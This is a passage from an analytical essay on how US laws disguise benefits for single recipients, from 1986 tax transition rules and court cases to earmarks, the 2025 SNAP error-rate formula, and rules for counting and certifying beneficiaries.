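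Jerry Carlton, the executor for a woman who died in 1985, did this with $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI. He sold them in December 1986 for $631,000 less than he had paid, and the deduction reduced the estate's tax by $2,501,161. After the loss on the shares, the estate gained nearly $1.9 million. Other executors could do the same, and a large enough trade could in principle eliminate an estate's entire tax bill.

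The tax authorities announced in January 1987 that they would allow the deduction only for shares that the dead person had owned, and Congress later added that condition to the law. The government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the original wording was a "palpable drafting defect". The Court let the correction apply retroactively to Carlton.

A Treasury official explained to The Philadelphia Inquirer how errors like this happen. Committee staff estimated the cost of a tax break from the proposal, before anyone had settled the wording, then different people wrote the text, and nobody compared the two until afterwards. The deduction was meant to encourage employee ownership, not to single out one taxpayer in disguise, but a rifle shot can go wrong in the same way. A beneficiary count based on what a sponsor wants, instead of on the final text, can miss nearly everyone who qualifies.

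### Uninvited guests at Merrill Lynch's headquarters

The "world headquarters" clause also drew claims from companies it was not written for, though on a smaller scale. Besides Airborne Freight, the claimants included the Kjellstrom family, who owned Wisco, a metal-stamping company in Oregon, Wisconsin. Wisco had rented its building from its chief executive since 1974. In 1992 the family amended old tax returns to claim the credit. The tax authorities paid most of the refunds for one year, then decided that was a mistake and sued to recover the money.

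The trial judge ruled against the family, mainly because of evidence about whom Congress had meant to help. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Wisconsin, reached the same result in *United States v. Kjellstrom* for a different reason. It reasoned that the term "world headquarters" implies lesser headquarters elsewhere, and Wisco had none. The court expressly declined to hold that the clause could be limited to Merrill Lynch. It said the clause also covered "comparable companies", but that Wisco wasn't one.

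The Ninth Circuit's decision for Airborne conflicted less with Kjellstrom than Martin suggested. He described it as a break because he understood the Seventh Circuit to have reserved the clause for Merrill Lynch. The two courts did differ in emphasis, and an outsider won in the Ninth Circuit and lost in the Seventh. But Airborne had a new building and had counted on the credit when it agreed to the lease, so it might well have passed the Seventh Circuit's test too. In 1999, a Wisconsin trial court that had to follow the Seventh Circuit let Scott Paper's claim go forward, as projectfinance.law reported.

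Drafters of a disguised benefit face a trade-off between hiding it and limiting who can claim it. Exact dates like Unocal's attract attention but keep other companies out. The "world headquarters" clause was worded more generally, so it looked more like an ordinary rule, but other companies could claim under it. Its final sentence was more exact, extending the benefit to a securities firm with a lease dated June 18, 1986.

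### A second round in 1988

Congress usually follows a big tax law with a technical corrections bill, which fixes errors such as "spring cotton" where the drafters meant "spray cotton". By early 1988 lobbyists were trying to get new favours into the bill that would correct the 1986 Act. Some of their clients had failed to get a favour in the Act, and others were at a disadvantage because a competitor had got one.

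One draft clause concerned a charitable trust. It applied to the surviving spouse of someone who had lived in Tarrant County, Texas, and died on October 28, 1983, at age 75, leaving no more than $12.5 million. Barlett and Steele identified the spouse as Geraldine Ballard of Fort Worth and reported that the clause would save her husband's estate about $4 million in tax.

A search of local death records would leave very few people who fit a clause like this. Tarrant County had roughly a million people, so perhaps 20 died on an average day, and fewer than one of those would have been exactly 75. The tax dispute and the trust would narrow the search further. The $12.5 million ceiling barely helps identify the estate, since nearly every estate in the county was smaller.

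When the reporters asked Ballard about the clause, she said that she didn't understand it and that a bank handled the trust. But she asked whether they meant "the bill that Jim Wright was putting through". Wright represented Fort Worth and was Speaker of the House. Her remark suggested a possible sponsor but didn't prove that Wright had requested the clause.

This time the reporters published before Congress voted. The Pulitzer citation says the series aroused so much public indignation that Congress rejected special tax breaks for many politically connected people and businesses. The citation doesn't list the rejected proposals, so it doesn't show what happened to the Ballard clause. Public indignation also wasn't the only pressure on Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer had already reported that members might postpone the bill until after the November election, because each favour added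 to the deficit and encouraged colleagues to ask for more.

The bill still contained special rules. The Senate Finance Committee's *Technical Corrections Act of 1988* (1988), the report that accompanied the bill that August, has 400 pages on corrections to the 1986 Act. One heading is "Special rule for a mutual life insurance company". A heading like that helps readers find a special rule, but they would have to study the provision to find out whether it was a favour or a legitimate correction.

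### Apache Bend

Some taxpayers who had received no transition relief challenged the 1986 rules in the Apache Bend Apartments case. They asked the court to cancel the tax breaks for everyone rather than extend them to the challengers, arguing that Congress had chosen the winners by political access and so denied other people equal treatment. A trial court in Texas upheld the rules in 1988, and the challengers appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

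The government conceded much of their factual case. It told the appeals court that "political considerations definitely played a significant role in the selection process" and accepted that a very few taxpayers had received an extra benefit while many others bore the burden. The court also had the statements by Packwood and Durenberger.

The challengers still lost. Three judges heard the appeal in 1992, and Goldberg, writing for the court, agreed that the challengers had a right to sue but found the rules constitutional. He wrote that protecting people who had relied on the old law was a legitimate aim, and that Congress couldn't be expected to find every deserving taxpayer. Staff had examined more than 1,000 requests for relief and turned many down, including some from people with political influence, and the challengers had apparently never made one.

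A weakness in that argument is that a business without a lobbyist would hardly have known there was anything to ask for. Congress had published no general invitation to apply and no clear standards, and even Senator Levin had been unable to work out what the standards were.

The full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case, *Apache Bend Apartments, Ltd. v. United States*, and ruled in April 1993 that the challengers had no standing, which is the right to bring a case. The majority described their complaint as a general grievance shared by every taxpayer who had received no relief. The challengers were also contesting other people's tax bills, and those people weren't in court to defend themselves. The majority did not decide whether the rules were constitutional.

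Goldberg dissented, arguing that only people hurt by the same tax changes had a real grievance, and that they were a much smaller group than all taxpayers. He called it a "pernicious doctrine" that someone should have to lobby Congress before challenging a law. As an example of the rules, he cited one for corporations incorporated in Delaware on May 31, 1912, which fit exactly one company.

The majority suggested that the challengers could instead have sued for a refund and claimed the tax breaks for themselves. Airborne won its case that way five years later, but it met the conditions of the Merrill Lynch clause as written. A company incorporated on any other day in 1912 could not have made that argument.

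## Earmarks and formulas aimed at one recipient

Drafters can aim spending and benefit laws at one recipient too. They can single out a state or a public university by describing something about it, such as a past disaster, a high error rate or a role in an earlier programme, since an incorporation date wouldn't identify it. Other recipients can often meet these conditions too, either already or later. In several cases since 2009, the benefit reached places the sponsor wasn't trying to help, or never reached the intended one.

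### A disaster in every parish

The federal government and the states both pay for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government pays a larger share in poorer states. After Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in 2005, recovery spending raised average incomes there long enough to make the state look richer than it was. At the start of 2011, its federal share was due to fall by nearly 18 percentage points from 81.48%. The state's health secretary expected this to cost $900 million a year for three years, according to a news report quoted in Media Matters' *Wash. Times falsely claims Senate amendment would increase Louisiana's Medicaid reimbursement rate* (2009).

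Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana senator, got a clause into the 2010 health law to soften the fall. The text, which Dolbey reproduces, covered any state where the president had declared a major disaster in the past seven fiscal years and had found that every county or parish warranted federal aid. Only Louisiana qualified. (The word "parish" is a small clue, because Louisiana is the only state with parishes instead of counties, but federal laws often use both words.)

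Landrieu was open about what the clause was for. According to a newspaper report quoted by Media Matters (2010), she put its cost at $300 million and insisted that it was right on the merits and hadn't bought her vote. Opponents called it the "Louisiana Purchase". The distortion in the formula was real, so the clause had a public justification even though it had only one beneficiary.

But the formula contained a mistake. The extra money should have come to about $200 million and ended after two years. The subsidy grew in later years, and in November 2011 the federal Medicaid agency put the total at $4.3 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The New Louisiana Purchase* (2012). Congress amended the formula twice in 2012. Another state could have qualified after a big enough disaster, but none had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid’s Federal Medical Assistance Percentage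 (FMAP), FY2014*. Counting the beneficiaries would therefore have correctly shown that only one state benefited, but not that the cost was more than 20 times too high. Finding that error required running the formula several years ahead.

### A hospital and a college

The same health law provided $100 million for a hospital at a public research university with its state's only public medical and dental school. Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut senator, had asked for the money, and his spokesman said Dodd hoped to claim it for the University of Connecticut. But the law left the choice of recipient to the federal health department. Dodd said the grant was not an earmark, since about a dozen states could apply. Michak (2010), in *UConn, with Eye on $100 Million in Federal Funds, Gets $8 Million*, reported that officials expected competition from institutions in as many as 11 states.

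At least four other states applied, according to CT Mirror (2010), and the department gave the money to Ohio State University. That left Connecticut $100 million short for a $362 million plan. CT Mirror concluded that the grant had "proved to be anything but" an earmark, which is fair under the House definition because the states had to compete. Dodd still wanted the money to go to Connecticut, but his criteria couldn't guarantee that.

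In 2017, Hillsdale College in Michigan came close to getting a tax exemption that it didn't yet need. The Senate's tax bill that year included a 1.4% tax on the investment income of private universities with large endowments per student. Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania senator, added an exemption for colleges that took no federal student aid. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, told the Senate that only Hillsdale would benefit. Toomey agreed that Hillsdale would be exempt, but answered that any college could choose to refuse federal money. At least nine others already did, according to the Hillsdale Collegian's *College may avoid endowment tax, despite exemption loss*.

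Toomey and Wyden could both be right. Several colleges refused federal aid, but Democrats said that only Hillsdale both refused it and had an endowment large enough to be taxed. As with the invented food plants, the conditions together were much narrower than either one alone.

By the time of the debate, however, Republicans had raised the tax threshold from $250,000 to $500,000 per student. Hillsdale's endowment was just over $360,000 per student, according to Pulse Nigeria, so it would have owed nothing even without the exemption. If that figure grew by 5% a year, the exemption would have become useful after about seven years. A reviewer counting the revised bill's beneficiaries would have found none and might have dismissed the exemption as harmless. The Senate voted 52 to 48 to remove the exemption, with four Republicans voting for removal.

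### The formula for Alaska

In the 2025 budget law, a concession meant for Alaska was worth far more to other states. It concerns SNAP, the food-aid programme formerly called food stamps. The federal government has always paid for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states must pay part of the cost. Each state's share depends on its error rate, the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of benefits. A state pays nothing if its error rate is below 6%, 5% of benefits if the rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher.

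Republican leaders wanted the vote of Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska senator who had objected to cuts in Medicaid and SNAP. Alaska had the country's worst SNAP error rate. A last-minute change on the Senate floor delayed the payments for states with very high rates. The change was nicknamed the "Alaska carveout", according to Debt Dispatch's *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties*.

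U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025) grants the delay if a state's error rate "multiplied by 1.5 is equal to or above 20 percent". Dividing 20 by 1.5 gives 13.33 recurring. The government publishes error rates to two decimal places, so the lowest rate that qualifies is 13.34%. (Some analysts give the threshold as 13.33%, and Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) describes it as anything above 13.32%. No state's rate for 2024 or 2025 falls in the gap.)

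The table covers every place that passed this threshold in fiscal year 2024 or 2025. The 2024 rates come from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. The 2025 rates and the costs come from the Center's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. The last column shows the estimated one-year cost to each place if it had to pay.

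| Place | 2024 error rate | 2025 error rate | Delay on 2025 rate? | State share for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 24.66% | 23.15% | Yes | $40 million |
| District of Columbia | 17.38% | 18.66% | Yes | $50 million |
| New Mexico | 14.61% | 16.81% | Yes | $150 million |
| Delaware | 12.37% | 16.00% | Yes | $40 million |
| Georgia | 15.65% | 15.21% | Yes | $500 million |
| Illinois | 11.56% | 14.67% | Yes | $650 million |
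| Oregon | 14.06% | 14.14% | Yes | $250 million |
| New York | 14.09% | 13.18% | No | $1,150 million |
| Maryland | 13.64% | 13.08% | No | $220 million |
| Florida | 15.13% | 12.97% | No | $900 million |
| Massachusetts | 14.10% | 12.49% | No | $350 million |
| New Jersey | 14.33% | 6.86% | No | $100 million |

The seven places with a delay would together save about $1.68 billion for each year they don't pay, with Alaska saving 2.4% of that. Illinois, which wasn't above the threshold when the law passed, saves 16 times as much as Alaska. Ten places qualified on the 2024 rates, the latest available when Congress voted. By the Center's earlier estimates, those ten would have saved about $3.9 billion a year, less than 1% of it in Alaska.

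A plain threshold of 20% would have covered only Alaska in both years. Multiplying by 1.5 added the others. The drafters may have wanted support from more states, or a better answer to the charge of favouring Alaska, but the wording doesn't show which.

The formula also gave some states a reason to make more mistakes. New York's 2025 error rate was 0.16 percentage points too low to qualify for the delay, so the state may have to pay $1.15 billion for fiscal year 2028, which is 15% of its roughly $7.7 billion in benefits. About $12 million more in wrong payments (0.16% of benefits) would have spared it a bill nearly a hundred times as large. An error rate of 13.34% or more in fiscal year 2026 would spare it two years of payments. New Jersey more than halved its error rate and lost the delay, though it would have owed nothing if it had got the rate below 6%.

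Debt Dispatch argues that states are already exploiting the delay. The 2025 rates are poor evidence for that, because fiscal year 2025 was more than three-quarters over when the law passed, and five of the nine states that had been above the threshold dropped below it. The 2026 rates, due by the end of June 2027, will be a better test. But they could rise even if no state exploits the delay, because states had to apply complicated new rules at short notice and a 43-day government shutdown disrupted the programme.

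Chance also affects which states get the delay, because officials estimate error rates from a sample of cases. If the sampling error had a standard deviation of one percentage point, a state with a true rate of 13.18% would have about a 44% chance of getting the delay. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, found that what states owe will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone.

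### Why the law didn't name the shuttle

Republicans passed the 2025 law through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, every provision in such a bill must have more than a "merely incidental" effect on the federal budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the first version of SNAP cost sharing broke the rule, as did extra Medicaid payments tailored to Alaska and Hawaii. A drafter facing this rule has a reason to prefer a general formula, even if everyone knows whom it is for.

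The same rule is usually given as the reason the law doesn't name the "space vehicle" it sends to a NASA centre. But the rule can't ban identifying recipients, because the law identifies several. Its SNAP rules let "noncontiguous" states, defined so that only Alaska and Hawaii qualify, ask for an exemption from work requirements. The space provisions, reproduced in full in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 40005* (2025), give $30 million to the Michoud Assembly Facility in New Orleans by name and $300 million to Houston's Johnson Space Center, which they identify by the 1973 resolution that named it. Another $325 million goes to a NASA contract that the law identifies only by its number and date, June 26, 2024. On that day NASA announced that SpaceX would build the craft to bring down the International Space Station.

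Naming the shuttle Discovery was probably a problem because the Smithsonian owned it. The Congressional Research Service describes two earlier bills that named Discovery and would have required the Smithsonian to transfer its title, which is more a change of ownership than a budget measure. The Senate had also sent its version to the Rules Committee, while the space provisions came from the Commerce Committee, and the Byrd rule bars matter outside the responsible committee's jurisdiction. Either problem could explain the vague wording, but outsiders can't easily check because the parliamentarian doesn't publish her decisions (The Washington Times, 2025).

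The vagueness created problems for the sponsors. The earlier bills dealt with ownership, but the final law doesn't, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether NASA's administrator can move something that belongs to the Smithsonian. The destination is also open to argument, because the law calls for a centre that helps run NASA's commercial crew programme, and NASA lists two lead centres for it, Johnson in Houston and Kennedy in Florida. The literal text would let NASA send a small Gemini capsule to Florida.

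The $85 million budget is a better clue to the target than the description, since few people would spend that much to move and house a capsule. The amount may still be too little for a shuttle. The Smithsonian reportedly estimated $50 million to $55 million for transport and about $325 million for preparations and a new building, though a private company thought it could move the shuttle for $8 million.

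### A Mars contract for the wrong company

The same part of the law set aside $700 million for a spacecraft to relay messages from Mars. NASA had to choose a proposal from a company that had received NASA money in fiscal year 2024 or 2025 to study ways of bringing Martian samples to Earth, and that had proposed a separate communications orbiter as part of such a mission. Both conditions depend on past events, much like the dates in the 1986 tax clauses, so they would soon shut out newcomers.

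Several observers thought the wording was meant for one company, Rocket Lab, according to Ars Technica's *NASA faces a crucial choice on a Mars spacecraft*. Their suspicion was reasonable but far from proof, since Rocket Lab's rivals had an interest in spreading it. Payload reported that at least eight companies had received study money, so most of the narrowing had to come from the second condition. Multiple sources told Ars Technica that the clause was badly written and had left the competition more open than intended.

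In January 2026 NASA published a list of the companies it considered eligible, including Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin, Rocket Lab and SpaceX. It withdrew the list within a day without explanation, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA outlines objectives for Mars communications orbiter*. On September 1, NASA gave the contract to Blue Origin (NASA, 2026). Either the clause failed to protect its intended beneficiary or the observers had misjudged whom it was for, and the award doesn't show which. A count of the clause's beneficiaries would have depended on how NASA read the old proposals.

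### How people found them

Barlett and Steele needed 15 months to investigate the 1986 tax favours, but some of these cases became public within days. Senate leaders presented a 383-page set of changes to the health bill on a Saturday in December 2009. By Sunday night, Dodd's office had confirmed that he was behind the hospital money, according to the Associated Press' *Health bill adds hospital money sought by Dodd* (2009). While the bill was still before the Senate, reporters also identified Louisiana as the only state that fitted Landrieu's clause.

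Sponsors made this easier because they wanted voters at home to know about the money. A senator has more reason to announce a hospital or a shuttle than a tax break for a donor. But announcements can go unnoticed. Cornyn's office had said openly that the "space vehicle" was Discovery, yet Axios' *Here's the "big, beautiful bill"'s $300 million pet project that few noticed* (2025) still presented it as news four weeks after the law took effect. Richard Durbin, an Illinois senator, called the plan "a heist" in a committee meeting that July, after the law had passed.

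Wyden objected to the Hillsdale exemption before the vote, when the Senate could still remove it. He had a motive to look for such provisions because he opposed the whole bill, and the college's political ties made it an attractive target. Opponents are therefore useful for detecting hidden benefits, but they choose which ones to attack. Associated Press (2017) quotes Wyden saying "I can't find anybody else in America who benefits", which is consistent with a search for other beneficiaries but doesn't show how thorough it was.

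Industry sources helped reporters with the Mars orbiter provision because rival companies knew who had proposed what. Budget analysts did the most to explain the SNAP formula. Everybody could guess that it was meant for Alaska, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities published a table applying it to each state's error rate, and showed how much of the money would go to other states. The Center opposes the cost sharing and wants a delay for every state, but its table is easy to check because the error rates are official and the threshold is in the law.

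### The cases nobody found

Researchers can study only the disguised benefits that somebody has detected, and those are unlikely to be typical. Most of the cases here involved a prominent bill, a sponsor who talked about the benefit or an opponent eager to expose it. A favour for a little-known company in a dull bill may involve none of these. If both political parties get something from a bill, neither has much reason to complain about the other's share.

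This selection problem affects estimates of how often these clauses succeed as well as how many there are. Hillsdale lost its exemption, Connecticut lost its grant and Rocket Lab lost the Mars contract, but these cases don't show that aiming at one recipient rarely works. A clause that fails makes a better news story than one that pays its intended beneficiary unnoticed, and publicity can itself cause the failure. Once newspapers have called a grant an earmark for Connecticut, officials may take extra care to run a fair competition.

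Comparing two independent searches can roughly estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If two teams each find 100 disguised benefits and 66 are on both lists, the second team found 66% of the first team's. If it also found 66% of all the benefits that exist, there are 100 ÷ 0.66, or about 152.

That estimate assumes that every benefit is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each team finds 80% of 100 obvious benefits and 10% of 200 well-hidden ones. Each team then lists 80 obvious and 20 hidden benefits, again 100 in total. On average, the lists share 64 obvious benefits and two hidden ones, 66 in total. The method again gives an estimate of 152, but the true number is 300.

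Thoroughly investigating a random sample of provisions would avoid this bias, provided that the investigators could recognise a hidden benefit. If 1% of provisions had a hidden target, a sample of 300 would contain three on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none. At three hours per provision, investigating that sample would take 900 hours.

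## Counting beneficiaries and certifying the result

Reporters and rival senators chose which provisions to investigate. Under the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, official staff would instead check every provision of a nearly finished tax bill and count the beneficiaries of each. The act let the president cancel individual items in a bill after signing it, including any "limited tax benefit", so Congress had to define that term. The count was meant to settle which provisions he could cancel.

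### One hundred beneficiaries, or ten

U.S. Congress' *Line Item Veto Act* (1996) set the limit at 100 beneficiaries for ordinary tax breaks and ten for transition relief. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose nonpartisan staff estimate what tax bills will cost, had to review each bill when a House-Senate conference committee was about to finish it. For each provision, a staff member would have gone through these steps:

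1. Decide whether the provision gives relief from a change in the tax code. If so, the limit is ten. If not, the limit is 100, and the provision matters only if it would reduce revenue in its first fiscal year or over its first five.
2. Count the beneficiaries in each fiscal year and take the lowest figure. Related businesses count as one beneficiary, and so do all holders of the same bond issue. A company's shareholders don't count separately from the company.
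3. If the figure is within the limit, look for an exception. An ordinary tax break is exempt if everyone in the same industry or activity, or everyone who owns the same type of property, gets the same treatment. It is also exempt if it treats people differently solely because of such things as a firm's size, a person's income or the amount involved. Transition relief is exempt if it protects all binding contracts that existed around the time Congress acted, or if it is a technical correction that costs nothing.
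4. List whatever is left in a statement to the conference committee, or declare that there is nothing to list.

The conference report on the law, U.S. House of Representatives' *Line Item Veto Act* (1996), has worked examples. One is a rule from the 1986 tax reform for any corporation that had incorporated in Delaware on August 20, 1959 and mainly financed dealers' stock or consumer purchases. It was transition relief, so it would have gone on the list if the staff expected ten or fewer taxpayers to benefit. A depreciation rule for carmakers' equipment would have stayed off, although the country has fewer than 100 carmakers, because any carmaker could use it. The conferees wanted to separate incentives for anyone who takes up an activity from favours to "a closed group of specific taxpayers". (Courts draw a similar line between open and closed classes.)

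Some cases were harder. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Draft analysis of issues and procedures* (1996) for applying the definition was 64 pages long.

The exception for size leaves a large gap. A tax break for every company above a round number of employees could have helped only the biggest company in the country and still stayed off the list, because it would have distinguished between firms solely by size. A break also restricted to one industry would have had a weaker claim to the exception, since size would no longer have been the only difference.

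The result can depend on whom the staff count, as another of the conferees' examples shows. A 1993 law gave a tax credit to people and companies that donated to any of 20 community development corporations, which the housing secretary would choose. The staff would have counted the donors, so if they had expected 101, the president couldn't have cancelled the credit, even though only 20 organisations would receive the donations. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* similarly warns that the ultimate beneficiaries of corporate tax breaks may be shareholders, employees or customers.

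Congress had considered a test that didn't depend on the number of beneficiaries. As Budget Counsel summarises it, the Senate's bill covered any revenue-losing provision that treated a taxpayer or targeted group better than others in a similar situation. A drafter can't avoid that test by adding a few more beneficiaries, but someone has to decide which taxpayers are in a similar situation, and the provision's sponsor has an interest in the answer. The final law kept a numerical threshold and included part of the Senate's test in its exceptions.

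### Eighty on the list, two cancelled

*Citations to Provisions in 1997 Reconciliation Acts* (Keith, 1997) reports that the staff identified 79 limited tax benefits in the 1997 Taxpayer Relief Act and one, concerning work by prison inmates, in the Balanced Budget Act of the same year. President Clinton signed both laws on August 5 and cancelled two of the 80 benefits on August 11. One let financial companies defer tax on some foreign earnings. The other let owners of certain farm processing businesses defer tax on their gains when they sold shares to farmers' cooperatives. The same day, he also cancelled a Medicaid provision that helped New York State.

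*The Line Item Veto Act After One Year*, a Congressional Budget Office memorandum (Davis and Rafferty, 1998), estimates that the two tax cancellations would have saved $178 million over five years. Of Clinton's 82 cancellations in 1997, 79 were in annual spending laws. He may have held back on the tax bill because he had just spent two years negotiating a budget agreement with Congress, so the fact that he left 78 listed benefits in place is poor evidence that he thought they were justified.

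The law gave conferees an unusual reason to disclose tax benefits. Budget Counsel's *Line Item Veto Act of 1996* explains that they could include the Joint Committee's statement in the bill or omit it. If they included it, the president could cancel only the tax benefits it listed. If they omitted it, he could apply the definition himself. Publishing a list of 79 provisions therefore protected every other tax provision in the bill from cancellation. Even a benefit the staff had missed was safe, because the law barred courts from reviewing the list.

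The statement had to identify provisions but did not have to name anyone who gained from them. In 1986 the Senate had published names without matching them to provisions. Readers of the statement still had to work out who benefited from each provision, although knowing which 79 provisions to look at would have saved Barlett and Steele a good deal of time.

Members of both chambers had already introduced bills in March 1997 to widen the definition, according to the Congressional Record's *Line Item Veto Act* index entry. Congress also identified limited tax benefits in a section of a 1998 transport law, as a U.S. Congress summary of that year's tax legislation shows.

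In June 1998 the Supreme Court struck the Act down in *Clinton v. City of New York*. The Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional* explains that the Court relied on the constitutional requirement that Congress present every bill to the president for approval or veto. A president who cancelled part of a law after signing it was in effect rewriting it alone. One of the challengers, an Idaho cooperative called Snake River Potato Growers, had hoped to use the cancelled farm provision and, like Bizcap, identified itself as a beneficiary by going to court.

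The case was about who may change a law, not about counting beneficiaries. But once the president could no longer cancel anything, the Joint Committee's list was no longer useful. Congress revived a version of the financial companies' tax break later in 1998 and made it permanent in 2015.

### What committees certify now

The House and Senate adopted new earmark disclosure rules in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *House and Senate Procedural Rules Concerning Earmark Disclosure* describes the main requirements. Each chamber must publish the earmarks it approves with the names of the members who sponsored them, and each sponsor must certify that they have no financial interest in the item. The rules also cover limited tax benefits and limited tariff benefits (cuts in import duty that help very few importers).

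| | 1996 Act | House rule | Senate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax break | 100 or fewer beneficiaries | 10 or fewer | One beneficiary or a "limited group" |
| Transition relief | 10 or fewer | One | No separate test |
| Further test | Exceptions for equal treatment, size and so on | Criteria "not uniform" (ordinary breaks only) | Criteria "not uniform" |
| Tariff cut | Not covered | 10 or fewer entities | 10 or fewer entities |
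| Who identifies it | Joint Committee on Taxation | Usually the committee reporting the bill | Committee chair or majority leader |

The House limits are a tenth of those in the 1996 Act, so a tax break with 11 beneficiaries or transition relief for two companies no longer counts. The "world headquarters" clause of 1986 would have been a limited tax benefit under the 1996 Act if the staff expected no more than ten firms to qualify. Under the House rule, the committee could have left it off the list if it expected just one claimant besides Merrill Lynch. At least three others eventually made a claim.

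The "not uniform" test may be an even bigger loophole. The Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law reproduces the House wording, under which a tax break counts as limited only if its criteria are "not uniform in application with respect to potential beneficiaries". The definition doesn't specify who the potential beneficiaries are. Suppose a deduction is open to any company that incorporated in Delaware on March 31, 1983. If the potential beneficiaries are all companies in the same line of business, the criteria are not uniform. If they are only the companies that meet the description, the criteria apply to all of them in the same way, so the deduction isn't limited, and hardly any disguised benefit would be.

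When a House committee reports a bill, its report must include either a list of these items or a statement that there are none. A member can object if both are missing, but can't use the rule to challenge a statement as false. The Senate requires the committee chair or the majority leader to certify that any such items have been online in searchable form for at least 48 hours before the vote. In both chambers, the person certifying probably wants the bill to pass.

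These statements can be very short. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Protecting Family and Small Business Tax Cuts Act of 2018* (2018), the heading for earmarks, limited tax benefits and limited tariff benefits shares page 49 with the next two headings and the start of a new part. That would have left no room to explain how anyone had counted each provision's beneficiaries. This probably did little harm here, because most of the bill concerned income tax rates, deductions and credits for millions of households.

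There is little evidence on whether counting beneficiaries and certifying the result works. Davis and Rafferty found no sign that Congress had redrafted bills in 1997 to protect items from the president, although state legislatures had used such tricks against their governors for years. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2018), a budget watchdog, told a House committee that before Congress stopped earmarking in 2011, the "sheer volume" of earmarks had made disclosure "inherently opaque". Few people will read a public list of thousands of items. Neither source measured how often a committee certified that a bill was clean when it wasn't.

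One proposal would have worsened the certifier's conflict of interest. The bill in the House Budget Committee's *Legislative Line Item Veto Act of 2006* (2006) would have let the president propose cancellations for Congress to approve, and would have had the chairmen of the two tax committees identify targeted tax benefits. In 1986 Packwood and Rostenkowski, who had handed out the transition rules, held those posts. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2006) noted that a Senate version would have exempted any tax break that helped more than a "limited group". Neither bill became law.

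The House and Senate rules were still in force in 2026. Congress resumed earmarking in 2021, left earmarks out of its full-year spending law of March 2025, and included them again in spending laws for fiscal year 2026. Official tax documents still show a provision's cost much better than they show how concentrated its benefits are. In May 2025, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) published a table of the revenue effect of each provision in the House's big tax bill for every year to 2034. The table lists the cost of extending lower income tax rates as $2.2 trillion, but it has no column for the number of beneficiaries.

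### The eleventh beneficiary

Counting beneficiaries can be hard because the data may be confidential or may not exist yet. Tax returns are confidential in the United States. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation can use them, but an outside reviewer has to rely on court files, company reports and registers. Even the staff have no returns for a tax break that hasn't started. They also have plenty of other work. According to the committee, members of Congress sent them 474 requests in 1986 and 3,580 in 2004, mostly for revenue estimates.

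Estimates near the limit are unreliable. Suppose 40 firms could use a transition rule and each has a 30% chance of claiming it in a given year. The expected number of claimants is 12, above the 1996 limit of ten, but the chance that ten or fewer firms claim is about 31%. If the rule lasts five years and each year is independent, the chance that at least one year has ten or fewer claimants is about 84%. In practice it would be lower, because the same firms tend to claim every year. The 1996 method of taking the lowest year would therefore flag many rules that a single year's average would miss. It would also flag new incentives that start slowly. A credit for a new kind of battery might have three users in its first year and 400 in its fifth, and only the exception for equal treatment would keep it off the list.

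The count also depends on how staff treat affiliates. An early U.S. House of Representatives version of the line item veto counted all subsidiaries and affiliates of one parent company as a single beneficiary. The 1996 Act used the tax code's definitions of related businesses, which depend on how much of one company another owns. For ordinary subsidiaries the usual threshold is 80%, so 11 companies that were each 79% owned by the same parent might have counted as 11 beneficiaries. The definition in the current House rule doesn't address affiliates.

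A drafter who knows the limit can also add beneficiaries who hardly benefit. Suppose a clause is worth $50 million to one company, as Unocal's was, and $1,000 each to 100 others. It has 101 beneficiaries, so it passes the old test, though 99.8% of the money goes to one company. Economists have a measure of market concentration that deals with this. Square each beneficiary's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

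$$N = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

If all beneficiaries gain equally, *N* is the number of beneficiaries. For the padded clause it is 1.004. But this measure requires an estimate of each beneficiary's gain, which is harder to get than a list of who qualifies. It also doesn't identify the intended beneficiary. Congress wrote the SNAP formula for Alaska, but the seven places that avoid payments on their 2025 error rates have an *N* of about 3.7, mainly because of Illinois and Georgia.

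A provision could also avoid the 1996 test through timing. The test covered an ordinary tax break only if it lost revenue in its first year or over its first five years. It would not have covered a provision that raised a little money for five years, for instance by bringing some tax payments forward, and then lost a great deal, however few people the provision helped.

These tests don't apply to the many disguised benefits outside the tax code. Earmark rules cover spending, but the Senate's definition, like the House's, excludes money awarded by formula or competition, according to fedbudgetguy's *Congressionally Directed Spending (Earmarks) Explained*. Landrieu's Medicaid clause and the SNAP delay used formulas, while Dodd's hospital grant and the Mars orbiter contract involved competitions. The drafting that disguised these provisions also took them outside the definition, or at least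 gave their sponsors a good argument that it did. Regulatory exemptions aren't earmarks either, and a law that helps a company by restricting its competitor, as Microsoft's lobbyists wanted in Massachusetts, may involve no payment or tax break to count.

Some favours never appear in a bill. Members of Congress also write letters asking agencies to fund particular projects, which the think tank R Street calls "lettermarks" in *Exit Earmarks, Enter Lettermarks* (2017). R Street also gives the argument for earmarks, which is that they persuade members to support general laws that do nothing for their own districts. Members still need something to trade when earmarks are banned, and counting the beneficiaries of a bill's clauses will miss favours requested by letter.

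### Fifty-two cold stores

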